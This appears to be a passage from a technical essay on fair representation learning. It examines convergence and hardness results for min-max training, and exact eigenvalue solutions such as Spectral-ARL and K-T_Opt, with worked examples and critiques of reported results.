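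The theorem on gradient penalties doesn't carry over directly to fair representations. A GAN's real data stay fixed, whereas an encoder moves the vectors of both groups. The theorem also assumes that the two distributions match exactly at the optimum, but with a moderate λ they usually still differ there, because the target loss pulls the groups apart when base rates differ. The penalty is sensible to try, but its benefit varied even in GANs. It helped only slightly in two-dimensional tests. On large image datasets, training was stable with the penalty, but without it the output soon had very little variety.

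### Convergence to something that is not a solution

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that methods which solve the xy game can fail after a tiny change to it. They add a small term to the adversary's payoff:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The only stationary point is still (0, 0). For very small steps, half the squared distance from it changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, this rate is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. The players therefore move outwards from near the origin and inwards from far away, approaching a cycle of radius about 1.15 with no stationary point on it.

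Extra-gradient steps, alternating steps and schedules with several adversary steps per encoder step all converge to the same cycle. Hsieh and colleagues prove this for a wide class of methods, assuming that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that gradient noise has mean zero and finite variance. Players that start close enough to an attracting cycle and take small enough steps converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In simulations, the popular optimiser Adam also failed on the example. A gradient penalty with γ above ε would remove this cycle by cancelling the term that pushes y away from zero, but one doesn't usually know in advance which term to cancel.

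Another of their examples has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), surrounded by an unstable cycle. Players who start outside that cycle move towards a larger one, so they are unlikely to find the solution. Both examples have two parameters and polynomial payoffs. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large GANs, and they don't claim that cycles are the main cause of failed training.

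### What a local solution means

A Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, is the wrong standard for a company that publishes an encoder, because employers choose their models afterwards. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) makes the same point about GANs and proposes a definition that accounts for the order of play. At a local minimax point, the adversary's choice y is a local maximum of the payoff for the given x, and the first player's choice x is a local minimum of the payoff after the adversary has made its best small adjustment.

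Suppose the encoder chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², and the adversary chooses y to maximize it. If y stays at 0, then f = −x², so the encoder can lower f by moving x away from 0 in either direction, and (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But the adversary's best response to x is y = 2.5x, which makes f = 5.25x². With that response, x = 0 is the encoder's best choice, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

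Whether gradient descent-ascent finds this point depends on the two learning rates. With very small steps, it converges if the adversary learns faster than the encoder, circles if they learn equally fast, and moves away if the encoder learns faster. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that as the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the encoder's goes to infinity, the stable stopping points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This supports the practice of giving the adversary a higher learning rate, though no ratio is enough for every problem. In the xy game, for example, the players circle at any ratio.

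Stable stopping points may also miss the global solution. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, where the encoder chooses x to minimise f and the adversary chooses y between −2π and 2π to maximise it. At x = 0, the adversary's best replies are y = π and y = −π, which both give f = 1. At any other x, the adversary can raise f above 1, so x = 0 is the encoder's global optimum. But at (0, π) the slope of f in x is 0.2π, or about 0.63, so a gradient step moves the encoder away from x = 0. The adversary's best reply then jumps to near −π, which small steps from π won't reach quickly, if at all. The only stationary point in this range is (0, 0), where y gives the adversary its lowest possible value for x = 0.

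This trouble goes away if the company finds the adversary's best reply before each encoder step. Jin and colleagues show that if the payoff is smooth and has bounded slopes, the encoder then approaches a stationary point of its worst-case loss, max over y of f(x, y), within an error that depends on how accurately the company solves the adversary's problem. Their proof uses a smoothed version of the worst-case loss because the loss can have kinks. In the xy game with y between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |x|, and an encoder that starts at x = 1 and moves 0.1 at a time reaches zero in ten steps and then stays within 0.1 of it.

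HSIC's formula directly gives the adversary's best response within the kernel's family of functions. To find the bandwidth that reveals the most dependence, one could search a grid of values at each step, which would also come close to the exact maximum. No comparable method exists for a neural adversary, because the inner maximization problem is non-concave.

### How hard min-max problems are in general

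Complexity theory now rules out an efficient algorithm for avoiding all these traps in general smooth min-max problems. Daskalakis and colleagues proved the first major result in 2020. They consider a payoff whose slope is at most G and whose gradient changes at a rate of at most M. The players choose points in a polytope, a region with flat sides, inside the d-dimensional unit cube. The goal is to find a pair (x, y) at which neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of up to δ.

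The difficulty depends on δ. If δ is below ε/G, every point is a solution. If δ is below √(2ε/M), a solution always exists. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, this allows moves of up to 0.14. If δ is about as large as the whole region, there may be no solution, as with f(x, y) = (x − y)² on the interval from 0 to 1. In this case, even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard in general.

The 2020 theorem covers the middle range, where solutions are certain to exist. Finding one is PPAD-complete once δ is at least √(ε/M), even if G, M, 1/ε and 1/δ grow only polynomially with d. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm, and it includes the search for Nash equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without any assumption about PPAD, that a method that only evaluates f and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential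 in at least one of 1/ε, M, G and d. For the corresponding local minimisation, a number proportional to M/ε is enough.

However, the 2020 proof uses constraints that link x and y, so that one player's choice limits the other's. An encoder's weights don't limit an adversary's weights. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the lower bound holds even for payoffs that are concave in y, which are tractable when the players' constraints are separate, so the result depends on the linked constraints. In February 2025, *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* still described the general problem as wide open.

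A series of papers in 2026 closed this gap. In February, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from a cube. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues added the exponential lower bound on evaluations, which holds even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between evaluations. In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that PPAD-hardness holds even for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

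*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that min-max optimization can be hard even when each player controls only a single number between 0 and 1. To reach accuracy ε, any deterministic method needs a number of evaluations that grows at least in proportion to 1/√ε, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy can require ten times as many. That is manageable at ordinary accuracies, but it rules out deterministic methods whose number of evaluations grows only with the number of correct digits. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that access to the payoff's full description wouldn't help unless a class of problems called CLS is easy.

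These theorems concern stationary points, a much weaker goal than the global optimum, so they make a general guarantee for neural adversaries less likely. But they are worst-case results. The PPAD-hardness proofs build payoffs that encode logic circuits, and a fairness loss on census data may be far easier to optimize. The all-linear adversarial problem is easier, since Sadeghi and colleagues found its global optimum exactly in 2019 even though it is non-convex.

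### What stochastic gradient descent guarantees for HSIC

The hardness theorems don't apply to HSIC with fixed kernels, and stochastic gradient descent does have a guarantee there. It requires that the loss has a lower limit L*, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most M, and that the gradient estimates are correct on average with variance at most v. For a step size η of at most 1/M, a step from w to w′ then satisfies

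E[L(w′)] ≤ L(w) − (η/2) · ‖∇L(w)‖² + Mη²v/2.

The middle term is the progress from moving downhill, and the last is the harm done by noise. The loss can't fall below L*, so the progress over T steps has a limit. Adding up the inequality gives

average of E‖∇L‖² ≤ 2(L(w₀) − L*)/(ηT) + Mηv,

where w₀ is the starting point. Suppose M, v and the initial excess loss are all 1. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.03, so a typical gradient has a length of at most about 0.17. To make that ten times smaller we would need 100 million steps of size 0.0001. Without noise, gradient descent reaches a gradient of length ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

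A loss that includes HSIC meets these conditions if the encoder and target loss are smooth, the parameters stay within bounds, the kernels are fixed and smooth, and the minibatch estimate is unbiased. The usual HSIC estimate is biased, and recomputing the bandwidth from each minibatch also introduces bias. Networks with ReLU activations are not strictly smooth because ReLU has a kink at zero.

Hsieh and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent also avoids strict saddles if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Strict saddles are stationary points from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The proofs assume that the noise has some component in every direction. In practice, we can expect training to end near a local minimum, but we can't tell from the theory how its loss compares with that of the global minimum. Bernasconi and colleagues recall that no efficient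 method can be guaranteed to come close to the global minimum of every smooth non-convex function.

### Why non-convexity does not prove failure

Some non-convex problems have no bad local minima. One is to find the vector w of length 1 that minimises wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix. The problem is non-convex because w and −w are equally good, while their midpoint, zero, doesn't even have length 1. The stationary points are the eigenvectors of A, and the value at each is its eigenvalue. Take an eigenvector u whose eigenvalue a is not the smallest, and rotate it by an angle t towards an eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue b. The value becomes

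a · cos²t + b · sin²t,

which is below a for any small rotation. So u is not a local minimum, and every local minimum is global. Gradient descent that avoids saddles will therefore find the best w.

Some fair representation problems have a loss of the form wᵀAw, where w has length 1. For example, suppose the inputs X are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the encoder is Z = wᵀX. If we reward squared covariance between Z and the target Y, and penalise squared covariance between Z and the sensitive attribute S, then A is a matrix built from the covariances of X with Y and S. The penalty here is HSIC with linear kernels.

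A Gaussian kernel can create a bad local minimum. Suppose S is 1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers, and U is a skill score with a standard normal distribution in both groups. The target is Y = U + 4S. The encoder computes Z = U + wS, and the target predictor returns Z unchanged, so w is the only parameter. With squared error, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on Z, a linear kernel on gender coded as 0 or 1, and λ = 0.998, the loss is

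L(w) = 0.002 · (4 − w)² + 0.072 · (1 − exp(−2w²/3)).

The global minimum is at w = 0.16, with a loss of 0.031 and a largest possible parity gap of 13 points. Another local minimum, at almost exactly w = 4, has a loss of 0.072 and a largest possible gap of nearly 100 points. Gradient descent with small steps converges to this second minimum from any starting point above about w = 2.28. A company that first trained the encoder for accuracy and then added the HSIC penalty would start at w = 4 and stay there.

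The encoder gets stuck because the two groups are so far apart that their similarity is already close to zero. Moving them slightly closer barely changes HSIC, so even a very large weight on fairness produces almost no gradient. With a bandwidth of 4, the bad minimum disappears and gradient descent reaches the only remaining minimum, at w = 0.55. The example is extreme, since the target's group means are eight units apart and the original bandwidth is poorly suited to that distance. But the kernel is fixed and the gradient is exact, so training can fail even without an adversary or noise.

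The lack of a guarantee means only that no theorem rules out an encoder stopping at a poor local minimum or an adversarial game cycling. The theorems and examples don't show that either happens when someone trains a fair encoder on real data. To show that training missed a better solution, one would have to find an encoder of the same form with a clearly lower value of the same loss.

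## The case for solving for the global optimum exactly

If nobody can prove that gradient descent minimises a loss, researchers can choose a loss that algebra can minimise. Sadeghi and colleagues did this in 2019 with Spectral-ARL (adversarial representation learning), which restricts the encoder, the target predictor and the adversary so that linear algebra gives the best encoder directly. Their 2021 paper, which appeared in a journal in December 2022, drops the adversary. Its method, K-T_Opt, maximises a simplified form of HSIC between the representation and the target, and penalises the same measure between the representation and the sensitive attribute.

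With an exact solution, the data company doesn't have to choose a learning rate, starting point or stopping rule, and a regulator who repeats the calculation on the same data gets an equivalent encoder. If the encoder turns out badly, the company knows the problem must lie in the data, the loss or the family of encoders rather than the optimiser.

### The linear game

In the simplest version of Spectral-ARL, the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, and the target predictor and the adversary are linear regressions scored by squared error. Suppose an application has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Their covariances with the target Y are c_Y = (0.6, 0.6), and their covariances with the sensitive attribute S are c_S = (0.8, 0). Y and S also have variance 1. A one-dimensional encoder is Z = wᵀX, where w has length 1. The best regression on Z then leaves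 the predictor with a loss of 1 − (wᵀc_Y)² and the adversary with a loss of 1 − (wᵀc_S)². Apart from a constant, minimising the adversarial loss is the same as maximising

(1 − λ)(wᵀc_Y)² − λ(wᵀc_S)² = wᵀMw, where M = (1 − λ)c_Y c_Yᵀ − λc_S c_Sᵀ.

Even this small problem is non-convex. The encoders w = (0.41, 0.91) and w = (0.41, −0.91) hide S equally well, with a squared covariance of 0.11. Their average, (0.41, 0), keeps only X₁, the input that covaries with S. A linear adversary can rescale Z, so this vector's shorter length does not help hide S. Rescaled to unit length, it has a squared covariance of 0.64.

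The loss is also non-differentiable, for a related reason. If we multiply the encoder by 0.1, 0.01 and so on, the adversary's best loss stays the same, but it jumps when the encoder is exactly zero because Z then contains no information. Sadeghi and colleagues prove both properties for linear encoders and attribute the non-differentiability to the pseudo-inverse in the formula for the best regression.

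The solution is nevertheless simple, because wᵀMw is largest when w is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. At λ = 0.5, M has rows (−0.14, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.18), and its eigenvalues are 0.261 and −0.221. The best direction is the eigenvector for 0.261, which is (0.41, 0.91). Repeating the calculation at other values of λ gives the trade-off curve.

| λ | Best direction w | Squared covariance with Y | Squared covariance with S |
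|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | (0.41, 0.91) | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | (0.18, 0.98) | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| approaching 1 | (0, 1) | 0.36 | 0 |

The early gains in fairness reduce the covariance with Y relatively little. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 removes two thirds of the squared covariance with S and an eighth of the squared covariance with Y.

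### How many dimensions to keep

For an encoder with several dimensions, Sadeghi and colleagues treat each possible number of dimensions as a separate problem. With i dimensions, the best choice is the i eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the objective is the sum of those eigenvalues. The objective is therefore highest when the encoder uses every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue. The 2019 paper minimises instead of maximising, so its signs are reversed. In the example at λ = 0.5, a second dimension would add 0.09 to the squared covariance with Y but 0.53 to that with S, so the encoder should keep only one.

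Most practitioners choose the number of dimensions by hand, and a bad choice can hurt the result more than a poor optimiser. If the encoder in this example is an invertible 2-by-2 matrix, a linear adversary can undo it and recover both inputs, and so can the target predictor. All such encoders therefore have the same loss when the adversary and predictor are optimal, and that loss is 0.221 worse than the optimum. Because the loss is constant across these encoders, its gradient is zero and gives training no direction towards the one-dimensional solution.

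Keeping or dropping a direction whose eigenvalue is zero does not change the objective. The 2019 paper drops such directions because they can only give an adversary more information. In the 2021 paper, Sadeghi and colleagues instead put the best number of dimensions at the number of non-negative eigenvalues, which includes the zeros. Taken literally, this rule would keep both dimensions of the example at λ = 0, where the eigenvalues are 0.72 and 0, and the squared covariance with S would be 0.64 instead of 0.32. Their experiments seem to count only positive eigenvalues. At λ = 0 they report 15 dimensions for a target with 16 classes, three for a target with four classes and one for a yes-or-no target, which matches that count.

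A target with c classes contributes at most c − 1 positive eigenvalues, and the sensitive attribute can only reduce that number. This is a limitation for a company that sells vectors. If the target is "would do the job well", the optimal representation is a single score, which is of little use to an employer who wants to predict who will leave within a year. For unknown tasks, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest replacing the target with the input X, so that Z keeps as much of X as possible, but all their experiments use a specific target.

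### Kernels and the four bounds

If the inputs are correlated, Spectral-ARL first decorrelates them. The kernel version replaces X with each person's similarities to the training examples, which makes the encoder non-linear but keeps the eigenvector calculation. The predictor and the adversary are still linear functions of Z.

The same algebra gives the range of possible losses before anyone picks λ. In the example, the predictor's loss can't fall below 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and the fairest encoder that achieves this gives the adversary a loss of 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The adversary's loss can't exceed 1, the variance of S, and when it reaches 1, the predictor's loss is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A company can therefore work out that hiding S completely from a linear adversary would raise its predictor's loss from 0.28 to 0.64.

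In the supplement to the 2019 paper, Sadeghi and colleagues also describe a way to set the leakage directly. The user specifies a tolerated loss for the adversary, and the algorithm bisects the range of possible λ until the encoder's leakage is close enough. The bounds and this search give guarantees only for a linear adversary on the training sample, not for new data or for an adversary with hidden layers.

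### Results of Spectral-ARL

Sadeghi and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a network with two layers of 64 units to predict the sensitive attribute. This network is a stronger adversary than the linear one used in training. The percentages below are the accuracies of this network and the target classifier on two standard tabular datasets, Adult and German. The sensitive attribute is gender for Adult and age for German, which covers 1,000 people and has good or bad credit as its target.

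| Representation | Adult: income | Adult: gender | German: credit | German: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 85.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Adversary of Xie and colleagues | 84.4 | 67.7 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| Entropy version of Roy and Boddeti | 84.6 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Spectral-ARL, linear or kernel | 84.1 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Always guessing the larger group | – | 67.4 | – | 81.0 |

On Adult, Sadeghi and colleagues' method has the lowest income accuracy of the three methods, so their conclusion that it outperforms all the neural baselines is too generous there. They also rank leakage by the absolute distance from the guessing rate, which penalizes the entropy version for an adversary that did worse than guessing. Accuracy equal to the guessing rate is also weak evidence of independence, because rounded predictions can miss dependence that the adversary's probabilities reveal.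 The result on the German dataset is better, though the dataset is so small that the 1.9-point lead amounts to 19 people at most.

On the Adult dataset, the optimal linear encoder reduces 14 inputs to one number and gives the gender input a weight of almost zero. Sadeghi and colleagues present this as how the encoder achieves fairness, but other inputs, such as relationship status, also reveal gender. A linear encoder hides gender by making the contributions of all its inputs cancel, which might well require a substantial weight on gender itself.

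The clearest success is on Extended Yale B, a set of photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The task is to predict the person's identity while hiding the direction of the light. The training set had only 190 images, five per person, and the test set had 1,096.

| Representation | Light direction | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 96% | 78% |
| Adversary of Xie and colleagues | 57% | 89% |
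| Entropy version of Roy and Boddeti | 40% | 89% |
| Spectral-ARL, linear | 21% | 81% |
| Spectral-ARL, kernel | 20% | 86% |

Chance is 20% for the lighting, so the kernel encoder hid it from the adversary completely, while both neural methods left a lot of information about it. The kernel encoder's identity accuracy was three points lower than theirs. When Sadeghi and colleagues swapped the two attributes, hiding identity and predicting lighting, the adversary identified 3% of the people, about the chance rate, and the lighting classifier was right 94% of the time with the linear encoder and 96% with the kernel one. Lighting and identity are unrelated in this dataset, so an encoder can hide one without losing the other, which is rarely possible with gender and job performance labels.

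CIFAR-100 is the opposite case. It has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses such as types of vehicle. The encoder has to reveal the superclass and hide the class, but the class determines the superclass. An adversary that learned only the superclass could guess the class correctly 20% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Sadeghi and colleagues started from 64 features of a pretrained network and plotted the results without giving exact figures. The kernel encoder clearly beat the linear one, and its trade-off was comparable to those of the two neural methods, with higher target accuracy. The best number of dimensions fell from 19 at small λ to one at large λ.

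Sadeghi and colleagues also ran simultaneous gradient steps on the CIFAR-100 features. They call this training highly unstable on most of their datasets and report that it often got stuck, despite repeated attempts with different optimisers. Their synthetic experiment gives a cleaner comparison. It has 4,000 training points in three dimensions, with shape as the target and colour as the sensitive attribute. Gradient training, apparently also of a linear encoder, matched the exact linear solution at small λ and did worse at other values. This suggests that optimisation can matter even in a very simple problem. But the experiment compares classification accuracies, so it doesn't establish that the gradient runs ended at a higher value of the same loss.

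If they did, poor local optima were probably not the reason. When a one-dimensional linear encoder is trained against a fully trained linear adversary, every local optimum is global, by the same rotation argument that applies to wᵀAw. More likely causes are an adversary that lags behind the encoder, cycling, or an encoder with too many dimensions.

### Replacing the adversary with Dep

A linear adversary detects only linear dependence. K-T_Opt is meant to detect the rest without giving up the exact solution. Full HSIC would not allow one, because a Gaussian kernel on Z compares two people through exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²/2σ²), where the encoder f sits inside an exponential. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore transform only S:

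Dep(Z, S) = Σⱼ Σ_β Cov(Zⱼ, β(S))².

Here Zⱼ is the j-th coordinate of Z, and β runs over an orthonormal basis of the functions of S. In other words, Dep is HSIC with a linear kernel on Z and a rich one on S. K-T_Opt chooses the encoder that maximises

(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, S).

The method also replaces the prediction loss with a measure of dependence between Z and the target Y. The justification is a theorem for the case where λ = 0, the kernel on Y is linear and regularisation vanishes. In that case, a linear regression on the optimal Z predicts Y as well, in squared error, as any function of X can. The theorem doesn't cover positive λ or classification accuracy.

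Without a constraint, an encoder could make the objective as large as it liked by multiplying Z by a big number. K-T_Opt therefore requires that

Cov(fᵢ(X), fⱼ(X)) + γ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise,

where fᵢ is the function that computes coordinate i, ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ is the inner product in the encoder's RKHS, and γ is a small regularisation weight. Apart from the γ term, every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This is the whitening that prevents an encoder trained on HSIC from hiding dependence by shrinking Z, but here it is part of the problem instead of an estimate from each minibatch. The constraint costs no information. If no coordinate is redundant, one can turn any encoder into one that satisfies it by multiplying Z by an invertible matrix, and a user of the vectors can multiply by the inverse.

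### From Dep to an eigenvalue problem

Let Σ_SX be the cross-covariance operator between functions of X and functions of S. By definition, Cov(f(X), β(S)) = ⟨β, Σ_SX f⟩. The sum of these squared inner products over an orthonormal basis is the squared length of Σ_SX f, for the same reason that the squared coordinates of an ordinary vector add up to its squared length. So each coordinate contributes

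‖Σ_SX f‖² = ⟨f, Σ*_SX Σ_SX f⟩

to Dep(Z, S), where the star marks the adjoint, the counterpart of a matrix transpose. The same holds for Y. The objective and the constraint are then both quadratic in f, and the best coordinates solve the generalised eigenvalue problem

[(1 − λ)Σ*_YX Σ_YX − λΣ*_SX Σ_SX] f = τ(Σ_XX + γI) f.

The objective equals the sum of the eigenvalues τ that the encoder keeps. With linear kernels, uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and γ = 0, the left-hand operator is the matrix M and the right-hand operator is the identity. The table of directions above therefore also gives K-T_Opt's solution to the small example.

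For a sample of n people, let K_X, K_Y and K_S be the tables of similarities, H the centring matrix and L a matrix with LLᵀ = K_X. The problem becomes

(1/n²) · Lᵀ[(1 − λ)HK_Y H − λHK_S H]L u = τ(LᵀHL/n + γI) u.

Each eigenvector u determines the weights for one coordinate of the encoder. Tracing the curve requires forming the matrices only once and solving again for each λ, so it is practical to try many values. Sadeghi and colleagues used 100 values on synthetic data and 70 on real data.

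On synthetic data, keeping 15 dimensions at every λ, instead of using the eigenvalues to choose the number, gave a worse trade-off and never produced independence, presumably because at large λ the representation had to include directions with negative eigenvalues.

For a fixed number of dimensions, this objective has no bad local optima, so careful gradient steps that respect the constraint should reach the same answer as the eigenvalue solver. The global optimum is therefore attainable mainly because of the choice of Dep and of encoders that are linear in fixed features, rather than because of the solver. The guarantee applies to a problem chosen because it is easy to solve, and its value depends on how well that problem approximates the company's actual problem.

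### Sampling error and cost

The calculation is exact for the training sample, which differs from the population. Sadeghi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best value on the sample differs from the best value on the population by at most

rM · √(log(6/δ) / (0.22² n)) + a term of order 1/n,

where r is the number of dimensions and M is here an upper limit on the square of any coordinate of Z. For example, they used data on 76,225 people in Washington state from Folktables, a collection of US census data, and trained on 70% of them. With r = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.043.

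M is unlikely to be 1, though, because Z has a variance of about 1 and some people's values will lie well above 1. With a Gaussian kernel, the constraint guarantees only that M is at most 1/γ, so the bound could be 0.43 at γ = 0.1 and 4.3 at γ = 0.01. By comparison, a single coordinate can contribute at most about 1 to Dep. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest dividing Z by its largest value to control M, but that shrinks the objective by the same factor as the bound. Their proof also uses an inequality that holds for an encoder fixed before the data are drawn, whereas K-T_Opt fits the encoder to the data, so the constant is probably too small. The result is useful mainly for its rate, since a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of ten.

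As with kernel regression, solving the problem directly takes time proportional to n³. For the 137,877 training records from New York, one similarity table would need 152 gigabytes. Random Fourier features replace the table with d features per person. Sadeghi and colleagues used 5,000 features for the census data, which need 5.5 gigabytes. They report that finding the encoder takes time proportional to d³, but this omits the time to form the d-by-d matrices from the data. That step takes time proportional to nd², which is the larger part when n exceeds d. The total is still hundreds of times less than n³.

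The result is the global optimum among weighted sums of 5,000 random waves. It also depends on bandwidths set by the median heuristic and on a γ chosen from seven values by performance on validation data. A company still has to tune a model, but it has fewer settings to try and no failed runs.

### Whether Dep detects all dependence

Sadeghi and colleagues write that Dep captures all modes of dependence under the mild assumption that Z and β(S) are approximately jointly normal, in which case zero covariance would imply independence. They note that Z is a low-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional list of a person's similarities to n training examples, and cite 1984 work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman on the approximate normality of such projections.

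This argument has several problems. The 1984 result is about most projections, but K-T_Opt looks for the one most strongly related to the target, which may be far from normal. A long list of similarities also doesn't make the data high-dimensional. If X is a single number, the n similarities are all functions of that number, however large n is.

The age example shows that the claim is not true in general. If X = A and S = A², where A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the encoder Z = A has zero covariance with every function of S. Dep(Z, S) is therefore 0, although Z determines S and full HSIC detects the dependence.

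K-T_Opt can also choose this encoder. Suppose the target is Y = A with a linear kernel. The function A has a positive eigenvalue at every λ below 1, because it covaries with Y but with no function of S. The only other independent direction, A² minus its mean, has a negative eigenvalue for any positive λ. The global optimum is therefore Z proportional to A however much weight the company puts on fairness, and anyone can recover S from Z.

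The normality assumption also fails for the most common sensitive attributes. A function of gender takes only two values, so it can't be jointly normal with anything. Zero Dep therefore means only that the averages for men and women are equal, as with the early HSIC penalties on predictions. Suppose both groups' scores are normal with mean zero, but the variance is 1.6 for men and 0.4 for women. With equal numbers of each, the overall variance is 1 and Dep is zero. An employer that interviews everyone with a score above 1.5 would interview 12% of the men and 0.9% of the women. If it instead interviewed everyone with a score above 0.86 or below -0.86, the parity gap would be 32 percentage points.

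Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that if normality fails, Dep measures only whether Z is mean independent of S. They describe this as how well a predictor could infer Z from S. The company is instead worried that an employer will infer S from Z.

This is close to the flaw they find in squared-error adversaries, with the variables swapped. An optimal squared-error adversary enforces E[S|Z] = E[S], while Dep enforces E[Z|S] = E[Z]. When S is binary, only the adversary's condition is equivalent to full independence. A perfectly trained neural adversary with squared error would therefore detect more dependence on gender than Dep can, although perfect training can't be guaranteed.

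They answered doubts about normality empirically, by plotting Dep against another measure of unfairness for the encoders that K-T_Opt found at different values of λ. The two measures rose and fell together on all four datasets and approached zero together. On the synthetic data, the other measure was kernel canonical correlation, which detects any kind of dependence when used with Gaussian kernels. On the census data and on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, it was the variation in the target predictor's outputs across groups. This variation reflects only one prediction, so it can't show what another model could recover from Z.

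The synthetic data also happen to favour Dep. Each input is cos(πU/6) plus a little noise, where U is normal, and half of the coordinates of S are sin(πU/6) for the same U. A given cosine is equally likely to come from a positive or a negative U, so the average of S doesn't change with X and a squared-error adversary learns nothing about those coordinates. But the sine almost always determines the cosine, so the average of X changes with S and Dep detects the dependence. If the sine and cosine were swapped, passing an input straight through as Z would give a Dep of zero on the matching coordinate of S, even though a non-linear adversary could recover that coordinate almost exactly.

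The plots are reasonable evidence that Dep worked on these datasets. For a new dataset, it is prudent to fit a few probes and to compute full HSIC on the finished encoder, which takes one evaluation and no training.

### What the optimum leaves out

Since standard kernels do poorly on raw images, Sadeghi and colleagues first trained a neural network on CelebA to predict the target, a label for high cheekbones, and used 256 of its features as X. They also learned the numerical codes for categorical census inputs by predicting the target. The exact solver therefore finds the best encoder on top of features learned by gradient descent with no regard for fairness. If those features mix gender and cheekbones in a way that no kernel encoder can separate, the solver can only discard both. A neural encoder trained from the images could learn different features, and even a mediocre local optimum in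 that larger family of encoders might be better than the global optimum in the smaller one.

The restriction matters less if the company already works with frozen features. Sadeghi and colleagues recommended their 2019 method for making existing pretrained representations fairer. A recruiter that encodes CVs with a ready-made text model could add the exact encoder as a last step without retraining anything. The recruiter should probably leave the sensitive attribute among the inputs, since removing age from the Washington data made the trade-off slightly worse.

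A weighted sum can also miss parts of the trade-off curve. Suppose X₁ has a covariance of 0.6 with Y and 0.8 with S, and X₂ is unrelated to both. For λ below 0.36, the optimal encoder keeps X₁, which has squared covariances of 0.36 with Y and 0.64 with S. For λ above 0.36, it keeps nothing. A company that could accept a squared covariance of 0.32 with S might prefer Z = (X₁ + X₂)/√2, which uses X₂ as noise and has a squared covariance of 0.18 with Y. No value of λ selects this encoder. The halving search from the 2019 supplement would converge to λ = 0.36 without ever reaching the requested leakage of 0.32.

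Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in both papers. They found that varying λ covered nearly the whole curve on every dataset in the 2021 paper except the New York census data. In the doctoral dissertation *Invariant Representation Learning via Functions in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Sadeghi (2023) lists the problem among the limitations of both methods. Sadeghi adds that the solution is optimal only for measures like HSIC, and may not be for kernel canonical correlation or the constrained covariance. Both methods aim for demographic parity, and Sadeghi leaves equalized odds to future work.

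The 2021 paper reports that K-T_Opt achieves better trade-offs than neural encoders trained on HSIC. It attributes this to the neural encoders' lack of a convergence guarantee, but K-T_Opt also uses a different loss and a different encoder, which may contribute to the difference. Someone who needs a neural encoder can still solve for the predictor and the adversary exactly at each step, as in another chapter of the dissertation, but loses the guarantee of reaching the global optimum.

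## The case for keeping gradient training and making it converge

The exact solutions work only for encoders that are linear in fixed features. Training an encoder on raw text or photographs requires gradients, but it can still have a weaker guarantee, that training converges to a stationary point of the intended loss. Adversarial training with neural networks lacks even that guarantee. Several methods keep gradient steps but change the dependence term to make a guarantee possible, or at least to remove one source of trouble.

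### Solving for the adversary at every step

*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) introduces OptNet-ARL, which keeps a deep encoder but replaces the neural adversary with kernel ridge regression, whose best weights can be computed from a formula. The adversary predicts S as a weighted sum of the Gaussian similarities between an encoded vector and the others, and the target predictor has the same form.

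Let K be the centred table of similarities between n representations, and s the list of centred attribute values. The adversary chooses weights a to minimise

(1/n) · ‖s − Ka‖² + γ‖a‖²,

where γ controls the regularisation. The best weights are a = (K² + nγI)⁻¹Ks, and they leave the adversary with a loss of

J_S = (1/n) · [‖s‖² − sᵀK(K² + nγI)⁻¹Ks].

Applying the same formula to the target gives J_Y. The encoder then minimises (1 − λ)J_Y − λJ_S. This objective depends only on the encoder's parameters, so the min-max problem has become an ordinary minimisation.

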